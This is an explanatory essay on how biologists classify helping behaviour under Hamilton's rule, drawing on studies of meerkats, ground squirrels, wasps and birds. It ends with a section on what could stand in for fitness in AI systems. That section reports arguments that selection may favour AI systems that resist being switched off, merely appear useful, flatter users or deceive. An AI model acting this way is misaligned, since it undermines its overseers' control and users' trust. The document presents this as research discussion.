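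Helpers may be drawn to breeders that are already successful. A bird may join a successful pair because it stands to inherit their nest, and a young wasp may be more likely to stay with its mother if she is doing well. In studies of cooperative breeding, finding that pairs with helpers raise more young is therefore not enough to show that the helpers caused the difference.

Allen and colleagues also object that the method describes only the interval it was fitted to. Applying it to a later generation or to other conditions requires new data and a new fit. They cite an experiment on *Escherichia coli* bacteria, some of which produced an agent needed for antibiotic resistance. The experimenters concluded that knowing B, C and R for one mixture did not let them predict what would happen if they changed the population's structure or the cells' biochemistry.

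### The reply from the method's defenders

Gardner, West and Wild argued in 2011 that critics mistake the payoffs in a particular model for the b and c of Hamilton's rule. On their view, b and c are regression coefficients, which need not equal any single payoff. Kramer and Meunier likewise describe them as overall statistical associations. Defenders of this approach also deny that they are drawing inferences from data. They argue that writing out the covariances describes how selection works, so they don't need to test whether a straight line fits.

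Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, are more explicit about causes. They assume that social interactions affect reproductive success, use regression to model that relationship, and say they do not infer causality from the equation. This answers the objection to the rule raised by the hanger-on example, since a biologist who knew that hangers-on affect nobody would not call B a benefit. But it also means that the signs of B and C alone cannot classify an unfamiliar behaviour. Biologists need other evidence, usually from an experiment, that the act caused the change in the partner's fitness.

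Some defenders accept that the criticisms undermine the regression version for making predictions, but not as a way of organising research (Birch 2017, *The inclusive fitness controversy*; Levin and Grafen 2019, *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*). Organising research doesn't require a reliable label for each act, so the criticisms are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to classify individual acts.

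### An act that changes cell as it spreads

The calculation is also complicated when the effect of an act depends on what the partner does. Wild and West illustrate this with a simple game. If neither of two individuals cooperates, each has a baseline number of offspring. If only one cooperates, it has c fewer than the baseline and its partner has b more. If both cooperate, each has b − c + d more than the baseline, where d is a *synergistic* benefit that arises only when both take part. For example, the baseline could be 4, with b = 3, c = 1 and d = 2.

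| | Partner cooperates | Partner does not |
|---|---|---|
| Actor's offspring if it cooperates | 8 | 3 |
| Actor's offspring if it does not | 7 | 4 |
| Effect of cooperating on the actor | +1 | −1 |
| Effect of cooperating on the partner | +5 | +3 |

Cooperating is altruism towards a partner that does not cooperate and mutual benefit towards one that does. If pairs form at random and a share p of the population cooperates, the average effect on the actor is −1 + 2p. The behaviour is then altruism when fewer than half cooperate and mutual benefit when more than half do. Lehmann and Keller give a similar example, in which help works only when both partners give it. Under random pairing, however, selection would not turn the behaviour from altruism into mutual benefit, because cooperators decline whenever they are in the minority.

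Cooperators can cross this threshold if partners are somewhat related. Suppose that r is 1/4, so that a quarter of individuals have a partner of their own type and the rest have one drawn at random. Cooperators then average 0.25 + 1.5p more offspring than non-cooperators. This is positive at every p, so the behaviour spreads from rarity until everybody cooperates. As it spreads, its category in Hamilton's classification changes. The average effects on the actor show that the frequency at which this happens depends on how costs and benefits are calculated.

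| Share that cooperates | Effect for those who cooperate | Regression (−C) | Effect if a non-cooperator cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.2 | −0.36 | −0.7 |
| 40% | +0.1 | −0.12 | −0.4 |
| 60% | +0.4 | +0.12 | −0.1 |
| 80% | +0.7 | +0.36 | +0.2 |

The effect on the partner is always positive, so the behaviour is altruism when its effect on the actor is negative and mutual benefit when it is positive. For cooperators, the effect on the actor changes sign when a third of the population cooperates. It changes at a half in the regression and at two thirds for non-cooperators. These thresholds differ because relatedness makes cooperators more likely than non-cooperators to have cooperating partners, and the act benefits the actor only with such a partner. So even within the counterfactual method, the label depends on whether the observer takes the behaviour away from those who have it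 or gives it to those who lack it.

The game also shows how Hamilton's rule can fail. When cooperators are very rare, a biologist might measure a single act towards a non-cooperator, find b = 3 and c = 1, and calculate rb − c = 0.75 − 1 = −0.25. The rule would then predict that cooperation declines. But cooperation spreads, because a quarter of the few cooperators have a cooperating partner and receive the synergy benefit. The economist Matthijs van Veelen (2018) made the general point in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* that the rule can be violated when costs and benefits are counterfactual, but not when they are calculated by regression.

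Wild and West split synergy equally between the two parties. In a population that mixes completely, their cost is c − d/2 and their benefit is b + d/2, which here gives 0 and 4. These are also the regression values when half the population cooperates. Their formula assumes small fitness effects and is based on which type is more common over the long run, so it gives the act the same label at all frequencies. In this game the act is on the border between altruism and mutual benefit, and a slightly larger d would make it mutual benefit. Limited mixing also changes the label, because neighbours then compete with each other for places. When their mixing parameter m is 0.5 instead of 1, the cost becomes 1 and the benefit 3, and the act is altruism.

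### A rule with more than one benefit

An alternative is to keep the synergy as a separate term, as Queller did in a 1985 version of Hamilton's rule. His 1992 paper later combined all the effects into one b and one c. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, extends the 1985 version to any pattern of effects between two individuals. He writes fitness as a sum of terms, each a power of the actor's genetic score multiplied by a power of the partner's. Every term except the baseline and the actor's own linear cost has its own benefit, b, and its own relatedness, r. The behaviour spreads if the sum of the r × b products is greater than c.

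For the game above, the rule is

rb + r₁₁d > c, where r₁₁ = r + (1 − r)p.

When 20% cooperate, r₁₁ is 0.4, and the left side is 0.75 + 0.8 = 1.55. This exceeds the cost of 1 by 0.55, which is the cooperators' actual advantage. The values of b, c and d stay at 3, 1 and 2 however common cooperation becomes, and frequency affects the result only through r₁₁. In the two-term regression, B rises from 3.64 to 4.36 and C falls from 0.36 to −0.36 as cooperation increases from 20% to 80%. Van Veelen attributes these changes to fitting too simple a model.

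Van Veelen's main argument is that generality and correctness cannot justify preferring the standard rule, because an even simpler rule is also general and always correct. Suppose a biologist regresses fitness on the actor's own gene alone and leaves the partners out. For the bird that helps her full sister, this gives +0.5, the same as her inclusive fitness effect. The sign is right, since the gene spreads. But the result suggests that helping increases the helper's own reproduction, when it actually loses her a chick. Biologists add the partner's gene to the regression to separate its effect from that of the actor's gene. By the same reasoning, he says, they should add an interaction term where the partners' effects interact.

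He illustrates the general problem with simulated data on a non-social trait whose true effect on fitness had a linear coefficient of 0 and a quadratic coefficient of 1. A straight-line fit gave a slope of 0.984. Adding a quadratic term gave coefficients of 0.040 and 0.944, close to the true values.

Van Veelen concludes that testing whether Hamilton's rule holds is pointless, because the regression version cannot fail, and that researchers should instead find out what form the fitness function takes. In his reply to referees, he applied this conclusion to all 12 studies in a 2014 review of explicit tests of the rule.

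The journal *eLife* called van Veelen's paper a landmark, but one of the paper's three referees rejected it outright, arguing that Hamilton's rule is already exact and that the paper treats it as a linear approximation in need of repair. Another agreed with most of the mathematics but pointed out that supporters of the rule use its coefficients to describe a population, not to infer a model from it. As a compromise, this second referee suggested treating the coefficients as descriptions until someone uses them to predict or explain, at which point the ordinary standards of statistics apply. After the paper was revised, the second referee sided with van Veelen against the first, who had missed that van Veelen accepts the standard rule as general.

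The remaining referee welcomed the paper as a possible step towards reconciliation but doubted that it would be practical. Biologists rarely estimate even the three quantities in the standard rule, and usually test kin selection indirectly, by comparing species or groups that differ in relatedness. Allen adds in his commentary that the new rule, like the old one, does not predict the outcome of selection, because the outcome is still an input. He thinks the new rule's advantage is that its parameters describe the interaction meaningfully.

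The extra terms make the act harder to classify in the fourfold scheme. The constant c = 1 is the cost of cooperating with a non-cooperator, and no single number gives the cost of cooperating with a cooperator. An accurate description of the game must either place the act in two cells, depending on the partner, or average over partners and include how common each kind was.

### A correct total with misleading parts

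Scott and Wild (2023) give a step-by-step method in *How to make an inclusive-fitness model*. It adds up the changes an act makes to the actor and to a recipient, then subtracts an equal change from whoever has to make room. The result is the actor's own change plus r times the recipient's, as in Hamilton's rule. They warn, however, that even if the equation gets the total effect right, it may not separate direct from indirect effects well enough to classify the trait.

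One reason is that the "recipient" in such a model may be an average member of a group that includes the actor. In the earlier group of four, one member produces 12 for all to share, at a cost of 2 to itself. If the four are unrelated, the actor's relatedness to an average recipient is 1/4, because the actor is one of the four recipients. The equation gives −2 + ¼ × 12 = +1, so selection favours the act however it is classified. The act is mutual benefit, because the whole second term is the actor's own share of 3, but it looks like altruism because the first term is negative and the second positive.

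Another reason is that the compensating changes may affect the actor too. Biologists also disagree about these secondary effects in the case of spite. Scott and Wild advise anyone who wants to label a behaviour to look at its net effect on each individual, counting primary and secondary changes together.

### What a classifier has to declare

A label such as "altruism" is therefore incomplete without four pieces of information.

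In the synergy game, the baseline has to specify whose behaviour changes, how common cooperation is, and how much of the social environment stays in place. Wild and West discuss a species in which one member of each pair must help the other breed, or there are no young. If a pair raises two young, helping costs the helper two offspring and gives its partner two, provided that the partner would otherwise have helped. If the baseline removed all social help, helping would appear to cost nothing, because the helper could not breed alone. That makes no sense for an animal that could have made its partner help instead.

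The *currency* is the quantity the observer uses to measure costs and benefits. Whether an effect counts as a cost or a benefit can depend on whether it is measured in eggs, surviving offspring or long-run share of the gene pool. In the earlier example of a mixed pair with room for only two surviving young, the cooperator gained 0.2 units of resources but lost 0.14 surviving offspring.

The *time span* determines which consequences are included. If a helper later inherits a territory, for example, that benefit is included only if the time span is long enough. A regression covers only the interval between two counts of the population, so the resulting classification depends on the interval the biologist chose.

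An observer also has to say whether the recipients are only the partner, the whole group or the competitors who gain or lose places afterwards, and must leave the actor's own share out of the recipients' total.

Once these are specified, cooperation in the synergy game can be classified. Here, costs and benefits are counted in lifetime surviving offspring, the partner is the only recipient, and the baseline is the same actor not cooperating. When 40% of the population cooperates and r is 1/4, cooperating is mutual benefit on average for those who do it. For the other 60%, starting to cooperate would be altruism.

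## Animal help that turned out to benefit the helper

A meerkat that stands watch for its group while the others feed appears to make a sacrifice, because it goes without food. To classify the behaviour, a biologist would need to know how many offspring the lookout leaves over its lifetime and how many it would have left by feeding instead. Field biologists rarely know either number, so they look for situations in which altruism and self-interest would produce different behaviour. As a result, they have reclassified several apparent sacrifices as mutual benefit.

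### Meerkats on guard

In a meerkat group, one female breeds and the others help raise her young. Biologists had usually explained the animals' guard duty by kinship, because the guard protects relatives, or by reciprocity, because the others will guard in their turn. Newer models suggested that guarding might be the guard's own best option once its stomach is full and no other animal is on watch, because more food is then worth little to it and early sight of a predator is worth a lot.

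Clutton-Brock, O'Riain and colleagues (1999), in *Selfish sentinels in cooperative mammals*, found support for models in which animals guard for their own benefit. Meerkats guarded from safe sites, and solitary meerkats also spent part of their time on guard. Individuals seldom took two turns in a row, but the group kept no regular rota. When researchers fed them, meerkats guarded more and went back on guard sooner.

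A solitary meerkat has no groupmates to warn, so neither kinship nor reciprocity can explain its guarding. The lack of a rota counts against strict turn-taking, though not against looser forms of reciprocity. The finding that meerkats guard more after feeding is weaker evidence, because an altruist might do the same, since a well-fed animal also loses less by helping its relatives. Guarding from safe sites removes the risk that would have made it a sacrifice.

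Guarding by meerkats looks like mutual benefit. If a meerkat would guard just as much alone, its groupmates' safety is a by-product, and the guarding isn't cooperation in West and colleagues' sense. But if meerkats guard longer in company than they would alone, the extra time could still be a way of helping relatives. A comparison of guarding times alone and in groups would have to allow for each animal having less need to watch when others are watching too.

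### One squirrel, two alarm calls

Hamilton's own example of altruism was a bird's alarm call, which he assumed put the caller at slightly greater risk. The biologist Paul Sherman tested this assumption on Belding's ground squirrels, which live in mountain meadows in the western United States. The squirrels usually give a trill of several notes when a predatory mammal approaches and a single whistle when a hawk flies over.

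Sherman worked at Tioga Pass in California, where researchers had marked the animals since 1969 and knew their ages and maternal kinship. Females settle close to their birthplace and males move away. Yearling females had burrows on average 38 metres from the one where they were raised, and yearling males 224 metres. Females therefore live among relatives, while adult males usually don't.

In *Nepotism and the Evolution of Alarm Calls*, Sherman (1977) used this difference between the sexes to test whether trills warn kin. He and his assistants watched for 3,082 hours over three summers and saw marked squirrels and a predatory mammal, most often a weasel, at the same time on 102 occasions. At least one squirrel trilled in 40 of the 47 cases when only females were present, and in 4 of the 22 cases when only males were present.

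Kinship also mattered among the females. Breeding females with a living daughter or granddaughter, but no other close female relatives, trilled on 18 of the 27 occasions when they were present. Breeding females with no living close relatives trilled on 5 of 24. In a separate comparison, breeding females with a living mother or sister but no living descendants trilled on 13 of 18 occasions, and those without relatives trilled on 3 of 17. These samples are small, and the rates are unstable. Sherman also compared breeding and non-breeding females without close relatives, and the breeding females trilled on 14 of 19 occasions.

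Trilling attracted predators, which stalked or chased 14 of 107 callers but only 8 of 168 silent squirrels. Sherman later reported that mammals caught 12 of 153 callers and 6 of 149 silent squirrels from 1974 to 1982. He described this difference as significant at the 5% level, but according to an ordinary chi-squared test on these counts, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 16% of the time. The evidence that predators pursue callers more often is therefore stronger than the evidence that they kill callers more often.

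Sherman considered five alternatives to the idea that trills warn relatives:

- Trills might divert the predator to other prey. But callers usually sat upright, often on prominent rocks, and looked straight at the predator, and the other squirrels did not panic.
- They might discourage the predator. But coyotes, which seem to rely on surprise, pursued 5 of 39 callers and 3 of 41 silent animals, so if anything callers drew them.
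- They might deny the predator a meal and so keep it from coming back. But predators returned to the site of a kill after an average of 20.9 days, and to randomly chosen sites after 18.9 days.
- Callers might be repaying others or expecting repayment. But females with relatives called just as readily when animals that rarely called were nearby, and females without relatives mostly stayed silent among unrelated females who did call.
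- Groups with more callers might do better than groups with fewer. Sherman could not separate this from kinship, because the neighbouring females were relatives. He also found no silent populations when he took a dog to six other sites.

He concluded that the trill is most likely nepotism, meaning help to relatives. Nepotism falls into two of Hamilton's categories. If a trill saves the caller's daughter, it adds to the caller's own surviving offspring and can be mutually beneficial. If it saves her mother or sister, her only gain is indirect, so trilling is altruism. The best evidence for altruism therefore comes from females that had a mother or sister but no descendants. Of these, 13 of 18 trilled, compared with 3 of 17 females that had no relatives.

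Taken at face value, the capture figures imply that trilling adds 3.8 percentage points to the caller's risk per encounter. If she has only full sisters to warn, Hamilton's rule requires the trill to reduce their combined risk by more than 7.6 points. For half-sisters, which are common because females mate with several males, the reduction must exceed 15.3 points. The squirrels that stayed silent had a risk of only 4%, but many of them had presumably heard a trill. How many would have died without it is unknown, so the trill's benefit cannot be calculated.

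Sherman expected whistles to warn relatives too. To collect enough encounters with hawks, he first tried kites, model helicopters, boomerangs and frisbees, but the squirrels did not respond to them as they did to real hawks. He then had falconers fly two trained Harris's hawks across the meadow towards a lure while each observer watched one squirrel. The 141 flights produced 583 of the 664 encounters that Sherman (1985) analysed in *Alarm calls of Belding's ground squirrels to aerial predators*. The capture figures in the table come only from attacks by wild predators.

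| | Trill at mammals | Whistle at hawks |
|---|---|---|
| Who calls | Mostly females, more often those with living relatives | Both sexes and all ages equally often |
| When | Usually after reaching a lookout point | Usually while running for cover |
| Callers captured | 12 of 153 (8%) | 1 of 42 (2%) |
| Silent squirrels captured | 6 of 149 (4%) | 11 of 39 (28%) |

Females whistled equally often whether or not they had a living mother, sister or offspring. The squirrels in most danger were the most likely to whistle. All seven that were more than 5 metres from cover and directly under the hawk's path whistled, but none of the eight that were partly under cover and over 100 metres from the hawk did. If whistling were dangerous, the exposed squirrels would have had the most reason to keep quiet.

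Sherman suggested that a whistle protects the caller by making other squirrels run, which confuses the hawk and gives the caller a crowd to hide in. Among females with no living daughter or sister, those with close neighbours whistled on 40 of 81 occasions and those that nested far from others on 5 of 28, which supports this explanation.

Another possible explanation for the survival figures is that seeing the hawk, rather than whistling, saves the squirrel. A squirrel that whistles has usually seen the hawk, but a silent one may not have. Sherman therefore also compared only squirrels that had tried to escape. Among these, hawks killed 1 of the 42 that whistled and 5 of the 23 that didn't. This only reduces the problem, because the silent ones may have noticed the hawk later. He also could not rule out that the whistle startles the hawk or shows the hawk that it has been seen.

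The evidence still favours classifying the whistle as mutual benefit, while some trills remain altruistic. The choice of call depends more on how urgent the danger is than on the kind of predator. Of 14 whistles at mammals, 12 came from squirrels with the predator close behind them, and 21 of 31 trills at hawks came when the hawk was perching or walking. Treating "alarm calling" as one behaviour would group together acts that affect the caller differently.

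### Paper wasps that wait for a nest

The wasp *Polistes dominulus* lives for a single breeding season of about five months. In spring, females called foundresses build nests alone or in small groups. In a group, one dominant female lays almost all the eggs while the subordinates collect food for the larvae. Subordinates can breed, so each gives up a chance to raise her own young.

Biologists first tried to explain this by kinship. Full sisters in these wasps, as in ants, have a relatedness of 0.75, so a subordinate who helps a full sister satisfies Hamilton's rule if her sister gains more than 1.33 offspring for each one the subordinate gives up. Earlier calculations suggested that one subordinate adds too little to the nest's output to meet this condition, so even full sisters seemed to do better alone. In at least three populations, 15% to 35% of subordinates are unrelated to the dominant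 female, so for them rb is zero.

Those calculations left out what a subordinate gains if the dominant dies or weakens and she takes over the nest and its workers. Leadbeater, Carruthers and colleagues (2011), in *Nest Inheritance Is the Missing Source of Direct Fitness*, measured this gain for 1,113 foundresses on 228 nests in southern Spain. They marked every foundress, took a tissue sample from her leg and watched the nests to identify the dominant females. Because the wasps produce adult offspring from May to July, the researchers collected a different random set of nests at each of four points in the season and used genetic tests to identify the mothers of the pupae.

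Subordinates had more offspring of their own, on average, than females that nested alone. Of these offspring, 32% came from eggs laid while the dominant female was still alive, and 68% from eggs laid after the subordinate took over. Takeovers were uncommon, with an estimated 87% of original dominants keeping their position all season. If four subordinates share the remaining 13% chance equally, each has only about a 3% chance of inheriting. The average is high because the few that do inherit produce many offspring, and because even subordinates that never inherit can match a female nesting alone by laying some eggs.

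Offspring produced later in the season also matter more, because early offspring mostly become workers. On a separate set of 145 nests, the researchers put date marks on all 3,072 females that reached adulthood. Of the marked wasps they saw starting nests the next spring, 90 per cent came from the two summer periods, when the lone foundresses in the main sample produced no pupae. Counting pupae therefore understates the advantage of joining a group.

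Joining a group is mutual benefit for an unrelated subordinate, because she leaves more offspring than she probably would alone. For most related subordinates, Leadbeater and colleagues found that the indirect benefit was larger than the direct one. Their help still counts as mutual benefit because the direct effect is positive, but it would be misleading to explain why sisters help each other by inheritance alone. At least 12.8% of the unrelated subordinates had a sister in charge of a nest nearby, so some may have joined strangers because they failed to recognise their kin.

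The study compares joining a group with nesting alone, but not subordinates that work hard with those that do little. An unrelated subordinate that feeds larvae may do worse than an idle one, unless the others punish idleness or she may later inherit the workers she is raising. If working does leave her worse off, joining could still be mutually beneficial while some of her work is altruistic.

### Helping to enlarge one's own group

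An animal that helps raise others' young can also benefit without inheriting anything, because its own prospects improve as its group grows. Biologists call this *group augmentation*. West and colleagues credit a 2001 article by Hanna Kokko and co-workers with the idea that group augmentation can favour such help.

The direct effect of such help is the number of young added to the group, multiplied by the helper's gain from each, minus the offspring the helper loses by helping. For example, a helper might lose 0.3 offspring this year and add two young to the group. If each raises the helper's expected future offspring by 0.2, the direct effect is 0.4 − 0.3, or +0.1, and the help is mutually beneficial even if the young are unrelated to the helper. If only half of the young survive long enough to be useful, the direct effect is 0.2 − 0.3, or −0.1, and selection can favour the help only if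 it also benefits relatives.

A group member that doesn't help gains the same 0.4 without giving anything up, so under D. S. Wilson's definition helpers are weak altruists. Foster describes a related case in which unrelated insect queens found a nest together. Each queen's investment benefits the whole colony, and she recovers it later when she contributes to the colony's reproductive offspring. He expects such returns to be common in animal societies but hard to distinguish from the benefits of helping relatives, because a young animal that stays at home usually lives with its family, so the extra group members are also its kin.

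Among the wasps, nests with more foundresses were less likely to fail through predation or the death of foundresses, and those that survived produced more pupae. But a subordinate in a large group has more rivals for the dominant position. Subordinates gained most from inheritance in medium-sized groups, so extra members do not always help those already there. Testing group augmentation itself would require checking whether the young a helper raises go on to improve her own survival or reproduction, which could take years in long-lived birds and mammals.

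### Cases where the sacrifice held up

Insect workers are the clearest altruists. Foster describes them as spending their entire lives building, guarding and foraging to raise relatives. But part of their apparent sacrifice is forced, because workers police each other's egg-laying. Suppose one worker-laid egg in a hundred survives. A worker that lays 100 eggs then has one son, related to her by 1/2. Her brothers are related to her by 1/4, so she does better by not laying if the same effort would raise more than two extra brothers. Without policing, she would need to raise more than 200.

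A comparison of ten species, nine wasps and the honeybee, separates the effects of force and kinship. In colonies with a queen, workers police each other's eggs most in species where they are less closely related, which deters workers from laying. When the queen dies, workers compete to lay eggs, but in species where they are closely related, many still refrain. This is stronger evidence of altruism than restraint in a policed colony, because these workers give up a real chance of having sons. The comparison can't rule out the influence of other differences between the species, but kinship predicts both patterns.

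Male wild turkeys often court females in pairs, but only the dominant male mates. Science News' *Why a turkey helps a pal find a mate* describes how Alan Krakauer, then at the University of California, Berkeley, compared males courting alone with males courting in pairs. With a partner's help, the average dominant male fathered six more chicks than a male courting alone. Display partners are close relatives.

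The benefit b is 6 chicks, and r is 1/2 if the partners are full brothers, so rb is 3. The cost c is the number of chicks the subordinate would have fathered by courting alone. If that is one, rb − c is +2, and selection favours the help even though the helper has no chicks of his own. The result stays positive as long as he gives up fewer than three chicks, or fewer than 1.5 if the partners are half-brothers. This is altruism in Hamilton's sense, because the subordinate loses offspring and his brother gains them.

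Male manakins, which are small tropical birds, also court cooperatively, but for a different reason. DuVal (2007) describes how a dominant male and one or more subordinate partners perform synchronised dances for years. Earlier studies of long-tailed manakins indicated that the subordinates were not helping relatives and very rarely mated. With r near zero, rb can't make up for any lasting loss, so the subordinate must eventually benefit directly. Biologists believe he does so by inheriting his partner's breeding position. Their cooperation can thus be mutual benefit, unlike the altruism of turkeys.

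Long-tailed tits are a third case, and one of the few cooperatively breeding birds or mammals in which biologists have tested Hamilton's rule. In *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014) used records from a long-term study and found that helping to feed others' young reduced a bird's survival, so they classed the help as altruism. Measuring survival also partly addresses the problem of delayed benefits, since a helper that dies sooner has less time to receive any.

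### Counting offspring over a lifetime

To measure lifetime reproductive success, biologists need to identify individuals, follow them until they die and work out which young are theirs. The last step is often the hardest, because the female that feeds a brood may not be its mother. Leadbeater and colleagues tested parentage with nine *microsatellites*, short repeated stretches of DNA that vary in length between individuals. An offspring inherits one version of each from its mother. If a pupa has versions that the dominant female could not have passed on but a subordinate could, the subordinate is probably its mother.

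This method would miss offspring on nests that failed before collection, and more than half the nests failed. The researchers counted subordinates on those nests as having no pupae for that part of the season. Leaving out the failed nests would have biased the comparison, because small groups and lone females lose their nests more often.

Sherman could assign young squirrels to their mothers without genetic tests, because each female raises her litter alone in a burrow and his team marked the pups within days of their first appearance. Over 14 years, researchers at the site marked more than 3,500 animals, including about 2,000 pups from 400 litters. This did not identify the fathers, and many litters had more than one, so littermates could be full or half-siblings, with relatedness anywhere between 1/4 and 1/2.

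Even so, both squirrel studies measured the risk of attack or capture, not the effect of calling on lifetime offspring. They assumed that an animal that escapes goes on to reproduce normally. That is reasonable for comparing callers with silent animals of the same age and sex, but less so when callers are mostly older females. Older females have fewer reproductive years left, so they lose fewer future offspring if they are killed, and the same risk means a smaller c.

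*Hamilton's rule and the causes of social evolution* (Bourke 2014) brings together studies that estimated the quantities in Hamilton's rule for birds, mammals and social insects. Such estimates are useful partly because they can come out negative. Early calculations for paper wasps suggested that helpers should nest alone, yet nearly all of them joined groups, a sign that the calculations were missing a benefit. A biologist who assumed that the rule must hold and inferred b from the wasps' behaviour would not have found that benefit.

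### What the helper would have done otherwise

Leadbeater and colleagues had to estimate what subordinate wasps gave up from females that nested alone. Only 4% of the foundresses in the Spanish population were still alone once groups had settled, and these may have been wasps in poor condition or on poor sites that no others had joined. If so, subordinates might have done better alone than these females did, and the comparison would overstate the benefit of joining.

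The opposite bias can make help that benefits the helper look altruistic. Suppose that strong females could each raise four young alone, while weak ones could raise one. The strong ones breed, and the weak ones help and later raise an average of 1.5 young of their own. An observer who compares helpers with breeders will conclude that helping reduces a female's output by 2.5 young and call it altruism. But the weak females would have raised only one young each without helping, so they gain 0.5 on average.

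An experiment can avoid this if researchers, not the animals, decide which animals are in which situation. Clutton-Brock's team did this by feeding meerkats, and Sherman did it by choosing when a hawk appeared. But Sherman could not decide which squirrels would whistle, so his experiments are better evidence about when squirrels call than about what calling does for them. Removing a wasp's nestmates would force her to nest alone, but on a nest built by several females, a situation she would not have faced at the start of spring.

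In turkeys, this uncertainty affects the test of Hamilton's rule and the classification of the help differently. If subordinate males are smaller or younger than the males that court alone, they would probably have fathered fewer chicks alone than those males did. The true cost of helping is then lower than the estimate, which makes it more certain that selection favours the help. But it also weakens the case for calling the help altruism, which requires the helper to lose offspring. A subordinate that would have fathered no chicks alone loses none by helping. Foster still counts such help as altruism, but the 2007 definitions leave it unclassified.

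## What could take the place of fitness in AI systems

Biologists who disagree about what a turkey or a wasp gives up by helping still measure the loss in offspring. An AI model has no offspring, so placing its acts in Hamilton's grid requires another measure. Offspring are a convenient measure for three reasons. Each chick or pupa has identifiable parents, so an observer can credit it to one actor. It inherits its parents' genes, so an act that adds offspring makes the tendency behind the act more common. And the count ends when the animal dies, which gives a lifetime total.

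It is also less clear who the actor is. Developers train a model by adjusting its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds. They can run the same weights many times at once. Each run, or *instance*, works on its own task and has no access to the others unless somebody connects them. Successive versions from the same developer form a *model family*. An observer could treat the instance, the weights or the family as the actor, and a substitute for fitness that suits one may not suit the others.

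### Copies and continued use

The candidate most like offspring is the number of copies of a model that people run, or how much they use it. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, defines an AI's fitness as its "degree of propagation". He argues that AI systems meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: systems differ from one another, new versions resemble old ones, and some variants spread faster than others. The resemblance does not require anything like birth, because developers pass information on when they modify an old model, and even when they train a new one from scratch with the same architecture and data. The Price equation requires only similarity between one generation and the next, so the mathematics behind Hamilton's rule can carry over to AI systems.

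Web browsers show how a design can spread without reproduction. Google Chrome won users from Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and Microsoft now builds its competing Edge browser on the technology behind Chrome.

Hendrycks expects competition among AI systems to favour some traits that nobody asked for. A company is more likely to switch off a system that is easy to remove than one tightly integrated into its daily work. A system that only appears useful can spread as well as one that is useful. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so firms that use it may beat their rivals.

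Hendrycks's terms don't quite match Hamilton's. He counts nepotism as selfishness because it spreads the actor's own information. By this definition, an instance that gave up its computing time so that another copy of the same model could keep running would be selfish, but it would be altruistic if we treat the instance as the actor and measure gains and losses in running time. He also says that an AI that automates a task and leaves a person jobless is often behaving selfishly, without any selfish intent. The AI gains copies and the person loses income, so the gain and the loss are measured in different units.

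In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2024) accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that it must produce selfish systems. Dog breeding also meets these conditions, yet it made many breeds meek and obedient, because breeders often killed dogs that were aggressive towards people or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Most house cats choose their own mates, so cats are only partly domesticated, whereas humans decide which AI models to develop, release and withdraw. They conclude that AI systems are domesticated so far, and that selection would become blind only if systems "went feral" and copied themselves without supervision. They add that domesticated systems are not necessarily safe, since an army could breed AI systems for lethality as some people breed fighting dogs.

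Boudry and Friederich's argument is about which traits will spread, so the number of copies could still serve as the measure of fitness. If people run more copies of a helpful model because it is helpful, then helping raises the model's own fitness and counts as mutual benefit. Docility likewise raises a dog's fitness if breeders let the most docile dogs have the most puppies, though Boudry and Friederich call it the very opposite of selfishness, which is true of the dogs' temperament. By this measure, altruism would be help that reduced the model's future use, such as advising a customer to buy a competitor's better product.

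Researchers disagree about where breeding ends. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry separate "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes their objection that once developers publish a model's weights, users, hobbyists and competitors all copy and modify it, which "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". He replies that many breeders with different tastes are still breeders, and that medieval farmers produced crop varieties and dog breeds in this way.

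One of their examples comes close to having real offspring. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks one, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests the new version on programming problems. Boudry points out that people chose the tests, so this is breeding. Descendants can still be counted, because each agent has a known parent. An agent's act would be social if it changed how many descendants another agent left, as sharing a useful piece of code might.

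Commercial models are harder to count. A developer may start thousands of instances in a busy hour and stop them at night, so the number running at any moment mostly depends on demand. Total use until the developer withdraws the model is a better measure, and it resembles a lifetime total. But it leaves out successors, which can descend from more than one lineage. A new model may combine its predecessor's training data with a competitor's published methods. Boudry and Friederich note that natural selection "loses traction" when innovations cross freely between lineages. Nobody has a rule for how many offspring such a model represents, or for its relatedness to each source.

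Assigning credit is also a problem. If an instance flatters a user who then renews a subscription, the act slightly increases the model's use, but the instance gains nothing because it ends with the conversation. Millions of other conversations also affect the model's popularity, so no one could detect the effect of a single act.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry goes further and denies that there is any feedback once a model is in use. He argues that genes have interests because their future frequency depends on what they do, while nothing about a deployed model's propagation depends on how successfully it deceives anyone. This seems too strong, since his own earlier essay says that deception lowers a model's fitness because AI companies respond by retraining the model and selecting against it. There is feedback, but it depends on people noticing a general pattern and acting on it months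 later.

### Reinforcement during training

Training gives much faster feedback. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks, a grader or program gives the attempts scores, called *rewards*, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Under this proposal, a behaviour's fitness is the reward that makes it more or less common.

Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* generalises the idea, predicting that AI systems will have the "cognitive patterns", such as motivations, that lead to behaviour which gets those patterns selected. A motive persists because of what it makes the model do, much as a gene for helping persists because of what helpers do. Besides selecting through reward, developers also select among motives when they discard a model that fails a safety test.

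Natural selection and reinforcement learning both need variation. In a model, variation comes from chance, because the same weights can produce different responses to the same request. A behaviour that the model never tries cannot earn a reward, just as selection cannot favour a mutation that has not occurred. Both processes also depend on comparison. Adding one point to the reward for every response changes nothing, just as an equal number of extra offspring for everyone leaves gene frequencies unchanged.

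Reproduction and reinforcement learning differ in what they preserve. An animal that breeds successfully passes on copies of its genes, including those that had nothing to do with its success. Reinforcement learning adjusts one set of weights to make the actions that earned the reward more likely.

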